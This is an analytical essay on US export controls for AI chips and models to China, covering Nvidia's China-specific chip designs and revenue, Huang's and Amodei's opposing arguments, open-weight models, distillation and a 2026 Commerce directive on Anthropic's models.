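Developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software and Huawei's with an equivalent, CANN. Someone who has written years of code for one can't easily switch to the other. *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026), another set of notes on the interview, records Huang's argument that American influence grows as models built on American technology spread around the world. He said it would be a "horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek's next model ran best on Huawei's chips first.

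Epoch AI's analysis supports part of this. Nvidia improves CUDA by working with developers who push its chips to their limits, and Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei. Export controls move more of their work onto Huawei's chips, which gives them a reason to help and exposes faults for Huawei's engineers to fix. But Huawei's CANN remains years behind CUDA, and Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

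The main objection is that Beijing wants to end the dependence whatever sales Washington allows. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, agrees with Huang that the controls are a mistake, and points out that China launched a $47 billion fund for its chip industry in May 2024 and discourages its companies from buying Nvidia's chips. These facts also seem to count against the dependence argument, because American permission to buy the chips can't keep Chinese companies dependent for long if Beijing steers them away from Nvidia. Oxford Economics, in *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push*, also expects China to keep putting self-sufficiency first.

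A defender could reply that programmers write the code, not governments, and that every year Chinese programmers spend on CUDA delays the switch away from it. That delay is worth something to the United States. This seems right, but a delay supports a smaller r than permanent dependence would. Cutting off new chips also gives a government limited leverage, because the buyers keep the chips they already have.

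The dependence argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that China will get its compute anyway. If a Chinese chip does 80% of the job, k is small, but a buyer with such a good alternative isn't very dependent. A buyer without a good alternative is dependent, but refusing to sell to it would then deny it significant compute. Huang could reconcile the two claims by arguing that China is short of chips now but won't be later. In that case k is large today, and the United States has to weigh a certain gain for its rival now against an uncertain benefit to itself later.

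### A protected market for Huawei

In remarks prepared for the House committees, Huang said that restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where he believes America ceded leadership to China. EconoTimes reported both points in *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

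Huawei has gained customers. Bernstein analysts estimated that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI processors could fall to about 8%, from 66% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. By autumn 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu was saying that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei is also interested in foreign markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

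But Huawei is short of memory and advanced manufacturing, and having more customers wouldn't fix either shortage. If it can already sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold in China doesn't take a sale from it. Oxford Economics therefore expects imports to have an insignificant effect on Chinese chip production. Protection can still help Huawei by raising its prices and giving investors confidence that its customers will stay, and it will help more once memory is plentiful. The shortages also weaken the 5G comparison, because Huawei built its 5G business while TSMC could still make its chips.

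Selling H200s to China might even create the foreign competition that Huang fears. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a large AI data centre outside China, but argued that large imports of H200s would let Chinese cloud companies start building them there.

### Profits and research at home

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that large demand lets firms cut costs, pay for research and justify bigger investments, which is a general reason to think that lost sales harm innovation. A direct test would compare research at American chipmakers that lost Chinese sales with research at similar firms that didn't. Nvidia's accounts are a rougher guide, and they suggest that the effect is small at present. China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire. In the quarter that ended in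 July 2026, H200 shipments to Chinese customers brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Yet in March Huang predicted that Nvidia would sell at least $1 trillion worth of its two newest chip families through 2027 and still be unable to meet demand.

A firm that sells everything it can make loses little revenue by refusing one customer. The sale may also reduce the compute available to its home state. The Institute for Progress calculated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's more powerful B200s, because both use the same memory stacks. On that estimate, which assumes a fixed supply of memory, America loses 1.7 units of processing performance for every unit China gains, so r is negative in the state's rule.

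The same analysis found only weak public evidence that selling H200s already in stock would deprive American customers. Nvidia had about 700,000 of them in late 2025, when most buyers wanted newer chips. Scarcity is therefore a good objection to making more H200s for China, but not to selling existing stock. That objection will also weaken as factories expand, and the Chinese market could then matter much more for research budgets.

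### Military use, and the opposite position

None of the four premises settles what China does with the chips, and Nvidia claims to know little about it. Huang told the House committees that he was unfamiliar with military uses of Nvidia's technology and was not aware that the Chinese military used its chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority wrote that account, which is hostile to Huang. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) noted that Huang had once said he was certain that China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons.

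Huang now defers to the government on such questions, which is reasonable. Nvidia knows more than any official about software, customers and the cost of research, which mostly affect r. Intelligence agencies are likely to know more about the military part of k, so officials should probably give Huang's views less weight on that than on the subjects Nvidia knows better.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the opposite position. "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," he wrote on 27 July 2026, in a statement that also called for measures to slow China's AI development. He has described advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", and on that view k is very large, because every shipment adds more geniuses. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic had urged tighter export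 controls earlier the same month, arguing that Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised "distillation", or training their own models on the output of American ones.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this policy. It sells access to its models, and competitors such as Moonshot would find it harder to build theirs without good chips. While chips are scarce, fewer sales to China may also leave more for Anthropic. Mueller accuses the leading AI laboratories of seeking protection from competition. Officials who discount Huang's testimony because Nvidia would profit from a sale should therefore discount Amodei's too, given Anthropic's commercial interest in a refusal.

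### Telling interest from belief

The reasons firms give in public don't help much in distinguishing a conflict of interest from a disagreement about facts. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI firms and officials use the language of national security strategically to win looser rules, and quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri's subject is safety regulation, but a firm can use the same language to argue for or against an export. How firms act when their interests change, or when they stand to lose more from being wrong, should be more informative.

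One test of whether a firm's view depends on its commercial interest is whether the view changes when the revenue at stake changes. Nvidia's Chinese revenue fell from a fifth or more of its total to very little, and Huang's argument stayed the same. This isn't strong evidence of sincerity, because the revenue at stake includes sales that Nvidia hopes to make, and in May 2025 Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion. His statements on smuggling did change. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but he declined to stand by that remark before the House committees. Nvidia still hoped for Chinese revenue, but a false statement had become riskier and there were more reports of smuggling, so his earlier certainty may have reflected either interest or ignorance. Anthropic is harder to test this way, since its commercial interest and its stated view both favour refusing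 the sale.

People who don't sell chips or models disagree too, so part of the dispute is about facts. Mueller, an academic, sides with Huang, while McGuire and the Institute for Progress reach conclusions much closer to Amodei's. Epoch AI's figures mostly support denial, though its account of how Huawei's software could improve supports Huang. The disagreement is also narrower than the speeches suggest. Few of these sources think Huawei can match Nvidia soon, and they differ mainly over how the controls will affect China's industry in the long run.

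A firm's stated view is the best evidence of what it believes when that view goes against its interest. OpenAI joined dozens of companies in urging Washington not to restrict open models, even though Kimi K3, which anyone can download, competes with OpenAI's own products. That is some evidence that OpenAI's view is sincere, but the view concerns models rather than chips. Nvidia's investments also make it harder to tell where a firm's interest lies. Huang put them at $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, according to *Jensen Huang*, a summary of the interview with Patel. Nvidia therefore loses a little when Chinese developers catch up with American ones, and Anthropic risks annoying an investor when it opposes Nvidia's sales. Both firms still seem to have much more to gain than to lose from the positions they take.

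The hardest test is whether a firm would make or refuse a sale when doing so helped its home state but lost the firm money. Nvidia's record contains few clear cases. In March 2026 it reportedly moved manufacturing capacity from H200s to newer chips for American customers, but it was still waiting for Beijing to approve imports, and the newer chips were probably more profitable. Its willingness to pay the government 25% on H200 sales also proves little, because the sales would probably remain profitable. If Nvidia's overall margin of about 70% applies, it makes $18,900 on a $27,000 chip and keeps $12,150 after the payment. An offer to supply China at cost, purely to keep developers on CUDA, would be better evidence that Nvidia believes the dependence argument, though even that could be an investment in later profits.

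Amodei has taken two positions that might hurt Anthropic. He supports mandatory safety tests for all models, including Anthropic's, before release. He also denies that Anthropic has ever sought a ban on open models, although some in the industry blame the company for pushing the government towards closed ones, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). A ban would have hurt Moonshot, so opposing one goes against Anthropic's interest. Mandatory tests are a less convincing sacrifice, because they would cost smaller competitors more in proportion to their size. Neither position concerns chips. A better test would be his position on a policy that strengthened America but left Anthropic with less compute, such as reserving scarce chips for government laboratories.

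Huang may well believe every premise of the case for selling, but people often come to believe what is profitable for them. An executive who would believe that selling helps America whether or not it does gives officials no more information by saying so than one who would lie. In the example above, officials should therefore still put the chance at 40%.

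## Chipmakers selling to a rival state

Nvidia's products and accounts are better evidence of its aims than its chief executive's testimony. Since 2022 the firm has repeatedly had to decide what to build for Chinese customers, and whether to continue when the rules changed. It almost always did what a firm interested only in profit would have done. The American government's aims are harder to identify because they changed over the same period.

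### Chips built for the limit

Nvidia's A100 was just above the October 2022 limit on total processing performance (TPP) and exactly at the limit on link speed. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia reduced the link speed, which mattered less to its customers. The A800, launched in November 2022, had the same processing performance as the A100 but a slower link. Nvidia modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800 in March 2023.

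These are Nvidia's approximate peak figures, with speeds in gigabytes per second:

| Chip | TPP | Link speed | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

The A800 was an easy decision for Nvidia. It was an A100 with a slower link between chips, so it cost little to design, and it kept open a Chinese market worth a fifth or more of the firm's revenue. The US government wanted to hold back the training of large models in China. The slower link hindered training only a little, even though training spreads a model over many chips that constantly exchange results. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, after its engineers had reorganized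 the work so that the chips spent less time waiting for each other.

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test and judged chips on their arithmetic performance. The government also told Nvidia to stop unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800 immediately, according to *U.S. tells Nvidia to halt shipping some AI chips to China immediately*. For its next chip, the H20, Nvidia cut arithmetic performance instead of link speed. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, but it has the same link speed and faster memory. The milder class of controls under the new rule covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a density of about 2.9, so the 2,400 limit applied, and its TPP is 1.3% below that.

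Fast memory is valuable because, roughly speaking, a chip must read all of a model's weights from memory to produce each new word, and it does only a couple of operations with each weight. With a hypothetical model of 70 billion one-byte weights, an H20 could read all the weights 57 times a second and an H100 only 48 times. Each word takes about 140 billion operations, and even the H20 can do 296 trillion a second, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. For a single user, the H20 is therefore faster than the H100, even though Nvidia cut it down for China. The advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because it can then use one reading of the weights for all of them. The H20 is also much worse at training.

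When the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. Officials had evidently noticed that Nvidia kept those two specifications in the H20.

The government changed its view of the H20 again within four months. In August 2025 President Trump called the chip "obsolete" and confirmed that Nvidia would pay for permission to sell it, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. The H20's usefulness to a rival can't have fallen very far between April and August, even though chips become less useful as better ones appear. It seems more likely that officials gave more weight to the money, or that different officials were deciding.

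### Why a number attracts products just below it

Any numerical limit would give a profit-maximizing firm a reason to design chips that fall just below it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip earns its maker $5 of margin for every point of total processing performance (TPP), and that a chip at or above 2,400 needs a licence, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants one time in twenty. A chip with a TPP of 1,500 earns $7,500 and one with 2,399 earns about $12,000. At 2,401 the expected margin drops to $600. A chip that needs a licence would have to reach a TPP of about 48,000 to match the expected margin of one just under the limit. Economists call this *bunching* and also find it among taxpayers, whose reported incomes cluster just below the points where tax jumps.

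The rival's gain doesn't jump in the same way, since a chip at 2,399 is almost exactly as useful to a Chinese laboratory as one at 2,401. The limit may still be sound if officials set it at the point where s·m + r equals ψ·k. They should then be happy to see a chip just below it sold, and a firm that designs to the limit is only obeying the rule. But a chip's usefulness depends on several specifications, and the rule measured only one or two of them, so the firm could cut those and keep or even improve the rest.

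A government can respond by threatening to move the limit. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a firm redesigned a chip around a particular line in a way that enabled AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Such a threat shortens the time a firm can expect to sell a redesigned chip. The A800 was sold for less than a year and the H800 for about seven months. That was still long enough to make a profit, because neither chip needed much new design work.

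Later in 2025, Nvidia tried to sell China a chip that was well above the limits. The B30A was a scaled-down version of its newer Blackwell chips, and Nvidia had already given samples to Chinese customers when the White House told other agencies that it would not permit the sale, according to Business Recorder (2025). Nvidia then began modifying the design in the hope that officials would reconsider, but it had no numerical target and had to guess what they would accept.

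A month later the President allowed sales to China of the H200, which Nvidia hadn't designed for that market. It is an H100 with more and faster memory, and it has roughly six times the performance of the H20, according to The Daily Star's *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China*. Officials seem to have set the January 2026 limits to fit chips that were already on the market. The H200 is well within the limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500. The MI325X, from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, only just fits, with a TPP of about 20,900. It is hard to see why the danger to the United States would begin at 21,000, but that limit lets both firms sell a strong chip.

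By then the administration seems to have wanted the sales about as much as Nvidia did. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 exports faster.

### What the Chinese market was worth

Before the licence requirement blocked the H20, Nvidia's revenue from China was rising, even though China's share of its total revenue was falling. According to the firm's annual reports, revenue from China rose from $5.8 billion in the year ending January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later. China's share fell from 21% to 13% only because sales elsewhere grew faster. For the first two years or so, the controls affected which chips Chinese customers bought from Nvidia much more than how much they spent.

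The licence requirement of April 2025 led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge that quarter (NVIDIA, 2026). The charge covers H20s and parts that the firm had already made or ordered and no longer expected to sell, but not lost sales. Without it, Nvidia's gross margin for the quarter would have been about 71% instead of 61%. A chip designed for one country's limits has few buyers elsewhere, and Nvidia recovered only $180 million of the charge in the following quarter.

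A firm that has lost money this way should stop building stock for China unless someone else bears the risk, and Nvidia largely did. It left China out of its forecasts, though its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in August 2025 that H20 sales could still reach $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical issues receded (Fortune, 2025). They came to about $50 million, according to NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). When the H200 became legal to sell, Nvidia asked Chinese customers to pay the full price upfront, so they would lose the money if either government changed its policy.

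The H200 was also slow to bring in revenue. Nvidia had sold none to China by 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), and in July Kessler told Congress that there had still been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). BIS had licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China by May, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), but Beijing held sales back by letting in few of them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by AsiaOne.

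| Quarter ending | H20 or H200-family sales to China | All data-centre sales |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | None | $41 billion |
| October 2025 | About $50 million | $51 billion |
| July 2026 | Under $890 million | $89.0 billion |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $107.6 billion |

On the earnings call, Kress attributed the $2.4 billion in the latest quarter to "licensed Hopper data centre products", the family that includes the H200. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) also reports the figure as licensed Hopper revenue, though some press accounts treated it as revenue from less advanced chips. The $2.4 billion was 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, and Kress's forecast on the same call included no such revenue.

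Nvidia's decision to end the shipments is consistent with seeking only profit, because the sums involved are small. If Nvidia's overall gross margin of about 75% applies to these chips, and the government takes 25% of the price, then $2.4 billion of sales leaves Nvidia $1.2 billion. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter. A firm that cared only about profit would give up the Chinese sales if they added even two percentage points to the chance of losing the rest of its income, for example through a hostile Congress or a prosecution.

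Nvidia had reasons to worry about its position in Washington. Huang had resigned days before the company halted AI chip sales to China, partly over a relationship with the head of a firm under investigation for smuggling Nvidia's chips, and the board had just set up a committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair said "national security dynamics" were making major changes in the firm's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Beijing's restrictions may also have left few deliveries to make. The halt is even weaker evidence of Huang's own policy, because Kress announced it while he was out of office. *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump intervention* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that Nvidia reinstated him within a week, after President Trump had pushed for his return.

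The April 2025 requirement also stopped AMD from selling the MI308, a chip it had designed for China. AMD's charge was smaller than Nvidia's, at about $800 million, but each was roughly a tenth of the firm's revenue for the quarter. Because AMD has much thinner margins, the charge pushed it into a small operating loss, while Nvidia still made $21.6 billion. The two firms' chips are also partial substitutes. If only one firm refused to sell to China, the other could take some of its orders, so China would lose less capability than the refused chips could have added. A firm that did object to the rival's gain would therefore have less reason to hold back alone than under a rule that bound both.

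### When every chip already has a buyer

Nvidia reported that its revenue rose 65% to $215.9 billion in the year that ended in January 2026. In the latest quarter, revenue was about double that of a year earlier. On a cautious reading, this suggests that customers elsewhere wanted nearly all the chips Nvidia could make. Supporters of the export controls could go further and take it as proof that the controls cost Nvidia nothing.

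There is good evidence of a shortage. When the government stopped exports of the A800 and H800 in 2023, Nvidia expected no serious near-term effect on its earnings because demand elsewhere was so strong. In Nvidia's November 2025 results, Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out". A year later, Kress similarly said that the backlog of orders for newer chips would protect total revenue from the new American rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

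The first row of the table below gives the original figures for the worked sale. A shortage changes them. If the firm can't make another chip, and an American customer would have bought this one at a margin of $18,000, selling to the rival gains the firm only $2,000. If the chip would also have added $10,000 to American capability, beyond what the customer paid for it, r falls from $2,000 to −$8,000. In a third case, the firm has already made the chip, at a cost of $7,000, and nobody else wants it. The firm can't recover that cost by not selling, so m is the whole price of $27,000. All these figures are invented, and the state counts the whole margin (s = 1).

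| Supply | m | r | k | State's payoff, ψ = 0 | ψ = 1 | ψ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm can make more | $20,000 | $2,000 | $15,000 | $22,000 | $7,000 | −$8,000 |
| Sale displaces an American one | $2,000 | −$8,000 | $15,000 | −$6,000 | −$21,000 | −$36,000 |
| Unwanted stock | $27,000 | $2,000 | $15,000 | $29,000 | $14,000 | −$1,000 |

When the sale displaces an American one, the firm gains a tenth of what it gained before and the state loses much more. Even a state with no rival (ψ = 0) would object to the sale. The table keeps k constant, but k probably rises in a worldwide shortage, because a buyer Nvidia turns away can't easily find an equivalent chip elsewhere. If the chip would otherwise have gone to a neutral country rather than to an American customer, the home state loses less capability and r falls by less.

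The aims of the firm and its home state diverge more when the firm cannot make more chips, but a smaller charge would remove the divergence. Just over $2,000 a chip would make the firm prefer its American customer, compared with just over $20,000 when it can make more.

Sometimes the firm needs no such push, because the other customer is more profitable. That may be why Nvidia stopped making chips for China in March 2026, a halt reported in Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026). If making 100,000 H200s delays about 75,000 B200s, as the Institute for Progress estimated, and Nvidia keeps $12,150 on each H200 after the government's share, it earns more from the B200s if it makes more than $16,200 on each. That seems very likely for a newer and more expensive chip.

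The example assumes that the American sale is lost, but it may only be delayed. If the American customer waits three months and then buys, the firm eventually earns both margins. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the delay costs the firm $450, so m is $19,550. If the chip is useful for five years, American capability loses a twentieth of the $10,000, and r is $1,500. These values are close to those in the first row of the table. But in a shortage that lasts for years, each sale to China delays every customer in the queue, and some will buy from a competitor or give up. The real figures are probably between those in the first two rows.

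Some of the demand behind Nvidia's growth "without China" may have been Chinese. A Chinese company can rent Nvidia's chips in a Malaysian data centre, and Nvidia need not record the sale of those chips as Chinese revenue. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November 2026 rule on such rentals could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to Technopolis News. That is 10% to 14% of a year's sales at the latest quarter's rate, and several times what Nvidia was earning from licensed sales to China. Even the licensed H200s may mostly be for use abroad, because ByteDance and Tencent must keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

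The accounts also bear on the argument that Chinese profits pay for American research. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development and returned about $26 billion to shareholders. Spending that $26 billion on research instead would have more than quadrupled its research budget. An extra billion dollars from China would probably have gone mostly to shareholders, so the research part of r is small and the value of the money to the state depends on s. A lack of cash isn't limiting Nvidia's research now, though a larger expected market could still encourage it to plan more research in the long run.

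This could change when factories catch up with demand. A sale to China would then add to Nvidia's total instead of replacing another sale, and in the example the firm would gain ten times as much from each licence. The state would have less reason to refuse. At ψ = 1, its payoff would rise from −$21,000 to $7,000, so it would start approving sales even though it was no less worried about its rival.

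## Model providers and access for foreign users

A company that sells the use of an AI model normally keeps the model in its own or a partner's data centre and sends customers only the answers, so it can stop supplying them at any time. A chip that has reached China, by contrast, stays there whatever Washington decides next. Being able to end access affects how much the home state has to fear from the sale, and it matters to the firm because some of those customers may be trying to copy its product.

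### How a model differs from a chip

The power to end access is worth most when the harm would come late. Suppose the worked sale were five years of access to a model instead of a chip, with the same margin of $20,000, the same $2,000 gain for the home state and the same $15,000 gain for the rival, but with $10,000 of the rival's gain coming in the fifth year, during a crisis. (All these figures are invented.) A home state with ψ = 2 refuses the chip, which is worth −$8,000 to it. But it can allow four years of access and then end it, which is worth $16,000 + $1,600 − 2 × $5,000 = $7,600. If the rival gained the same amount every year, stopping early would shrink every term in proportion and couldn't turn a bad sale into a good one. Even after access ends, the customer keeps what it has already made with the model, such as software or a list of security holes.

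None of this applies to *open weights*, which a developer publishes for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy can run and change the model without the developer's help, and neither the developer nor its home state can recall it.

Another difference is that serving one more user costs little compared with training the model, so a foreign customer rarely displaces a domestic one, whereas a foreign buyer of scarce chips does. But Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the most powerful models are expensive to run, so AI laboratories typically subsidise them at first.

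A customer can also train its own model on the answers, which is the distillation that Anthropic complained about. Meta used its own Muse Spark model to train the smaller Muse Glimmer in this way, according to Fortune (2026). A competitor with access to a model can do the same without permission. Suppose a corporate customer brings in a margin of $50,000 a year, and one such customer in a hundred distils the model and costs the provider $10 million in lost profit. The expected loss of $100,000 per customer is more than the year's margin, so the provider should refuse them all even if it doesn't care about national security. Nvidia doesn't have this reason to turn customers away, because a customer can't learn to make an H200 by using one.

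### Four routes to a user in a rival state

| Route | What the firm earns | What the rival state gains | Can the home state stop it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Subscriptions and usage fees | Use of the model, and answers to train on | Yes, within hours |
| Resale through a cloud company | Fees, less the cloud company's share | The same | Yes, if the cloud company cooperates |
| Sale to a foreign subsidiary | The same fees, from a customer in a third country | The same, if the subsidiary passes on the benefit | Yes, if someone finds out who owns the customer |
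| Open weights | Nothing directly, but wider adoption | A permanent copy that it can modify in private | No |

Before June 2026, American export rules covered very little of foreign users' access to AI models. The January 2025 Diffusion Rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, but not open weights, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that using cloud software from abroad isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rules were therefore strictest about moving closed weights, which providers already have strong commercial reasons to guard.

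### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company that can't buy the best chips, or can't use the best American models, can rent chips in a foreign data centre and train its own model there. In a hypothetical lease of 10,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip per hour, the cloud company would earn $43.2 million. The customer keeps the trained model's weights when the lease ends, so the cloud company's home state can't take them back by cutting off access to the chips. The state has more leverage over a customer that rents chips to serve its users, because that customer needs the chips every day.

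Old opinions from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it hard to regulate renting chips to foreign users over the cloud, and bills in Congress would give the bureau explicit power over remote access. The remote-access rule that BIS issued on 19 November 2026 mostly avoids this problem by controlling the sale of chips to the data centre rather than their rental. The exporter then has to find out who will use the chips, although the cloud company is much better placed to know.

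BIS had already tried to make cloud companies more careful. In guidance issued with the Diffusion Rule, it warned of a substantial risk of *diversion*, the passing on of a legally sold product to a forbidden user or country. It described an American cloud company that trains an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm and then hands over the weights. The cloud company might be aiding a violation, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Chipmakers and industry associations urged the new administration to withdraw the Diffusion Rule, which they found too broad and burdensome.

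Cloud companies had similar reasons to dislike it. A company that only rents out computing has little commercial reason to refuse a tenant, because renting chips doesn't teach the tenant how to build a cloud business. Google has more reason to refuse, because it also sells its own models and a tenant might use its chips to train a competitor. Amazon also rents out computing, and it is Anthropic's largest investor. But in June 2026 its researchers found the flaw that led the government to restrict Anthropic's models, so cloud companies don't always favor more sales.

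### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already refused customers based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as AFP reported in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Some Chinese companies got around this by buying through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that it would also exclude any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in such countries, wherever the organisation operates, although American law didn't require this.

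The two main reasons Anthropic gave were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or work with the intelligence services, and that the customers might distil its models. The first is a security externality, and the second is partly a security externality and partly a threat to Anthropic's own profits.

An Anthropic executive put the revenue lost to the ban in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The lost profit would be smaller, and a purely commercial firm might have made the same choice. If the lost sales would have produced $100 million of profit, and a good Chinese copy of Anthropic's best model would cost the company $2 billion, the ban would pay for itself by reducing the chance of such a copy by five percentage points. Anthropic was still complaining of unauthorised distillation ten months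 later, so the ban didn't end the danger.

If Anthropic also hoped to please Washington, it gained little. Early in 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. Anthropic was thus stricter than the US government about the government's own use of its models as well as China's. The rivalry weight can't explain this refusal, because it had nothing to do with the rival's gain.

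### Meta's open weights and the Chinese military

Meta diverged in the other direction by publishing the weights of its Llama models. The terms forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers used the models anyway. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers trained a Llama 2 model further to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Two researchers at AVIC, a Chinese aviation company, had also used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming in electronic warfare. Meta called any use by the Chinese army "unauthorized", but it could not stop that use by closing an account, because the weights were public.

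It isn't clear that China gained much. ChatBIT's makers reported that it beat some other models, but they didn't explain how they measured performance. They used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Pineau had an interest in saying so, though the number is small. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, was more worried, because the tool seemed to do well in demonstrations of intelligence analysis and mission support.

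The gain also depends on what else the researchers could have downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that Chinese companies now lead in open weights. One more American model of similar quality therefore adds little to k, while publishing one of the best closed models would add more. They cite a test by British and American government institutes of how far models could get in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has open weights, got to step 17 on average, and the leading American models got to 28.5.

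Meta was laxer about open models than Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but its government hadn't decided to oppose what it was doing. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, McCaul responded to the news by calling for a bill that could have stopped American developers from publishing weights at all. But the Pentagon saw both benefits and drawbacks in open models, and two months later the Diffusion Rule exempted them. Within days of the news, Meta also opened Llama to American national security users (Fortune, 2024). That increased r, the gain to the United States, but couldn't reduce what China had already gained.

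Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it gives up less than Anthropic would by publishing a model. Still, its policy has changed with circumstances. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark earlier in 2026, citing safety. In August it published Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. Fortune suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. That seems at least as good an explanation as any new finding about safety, since the danger from the model can't have changed much in five days.

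In a letter published at the same time, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, supported continued export controls on chips and asked for fewer American restrictions on training data for open models, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*. The chip controls don't stop Meta from buying chips or publishing model weights, and may hold back its Chinese competitors.

### The June 2026 directive

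On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to send either model abroad or provide it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

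According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two legal grounds: a power in the 2018 Export Control Reform Act to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before treated access to a running model as an export. The diversion rule was also an odd basis for the order, because the rule concerned a few hostile countries and the order covered every foreigner.

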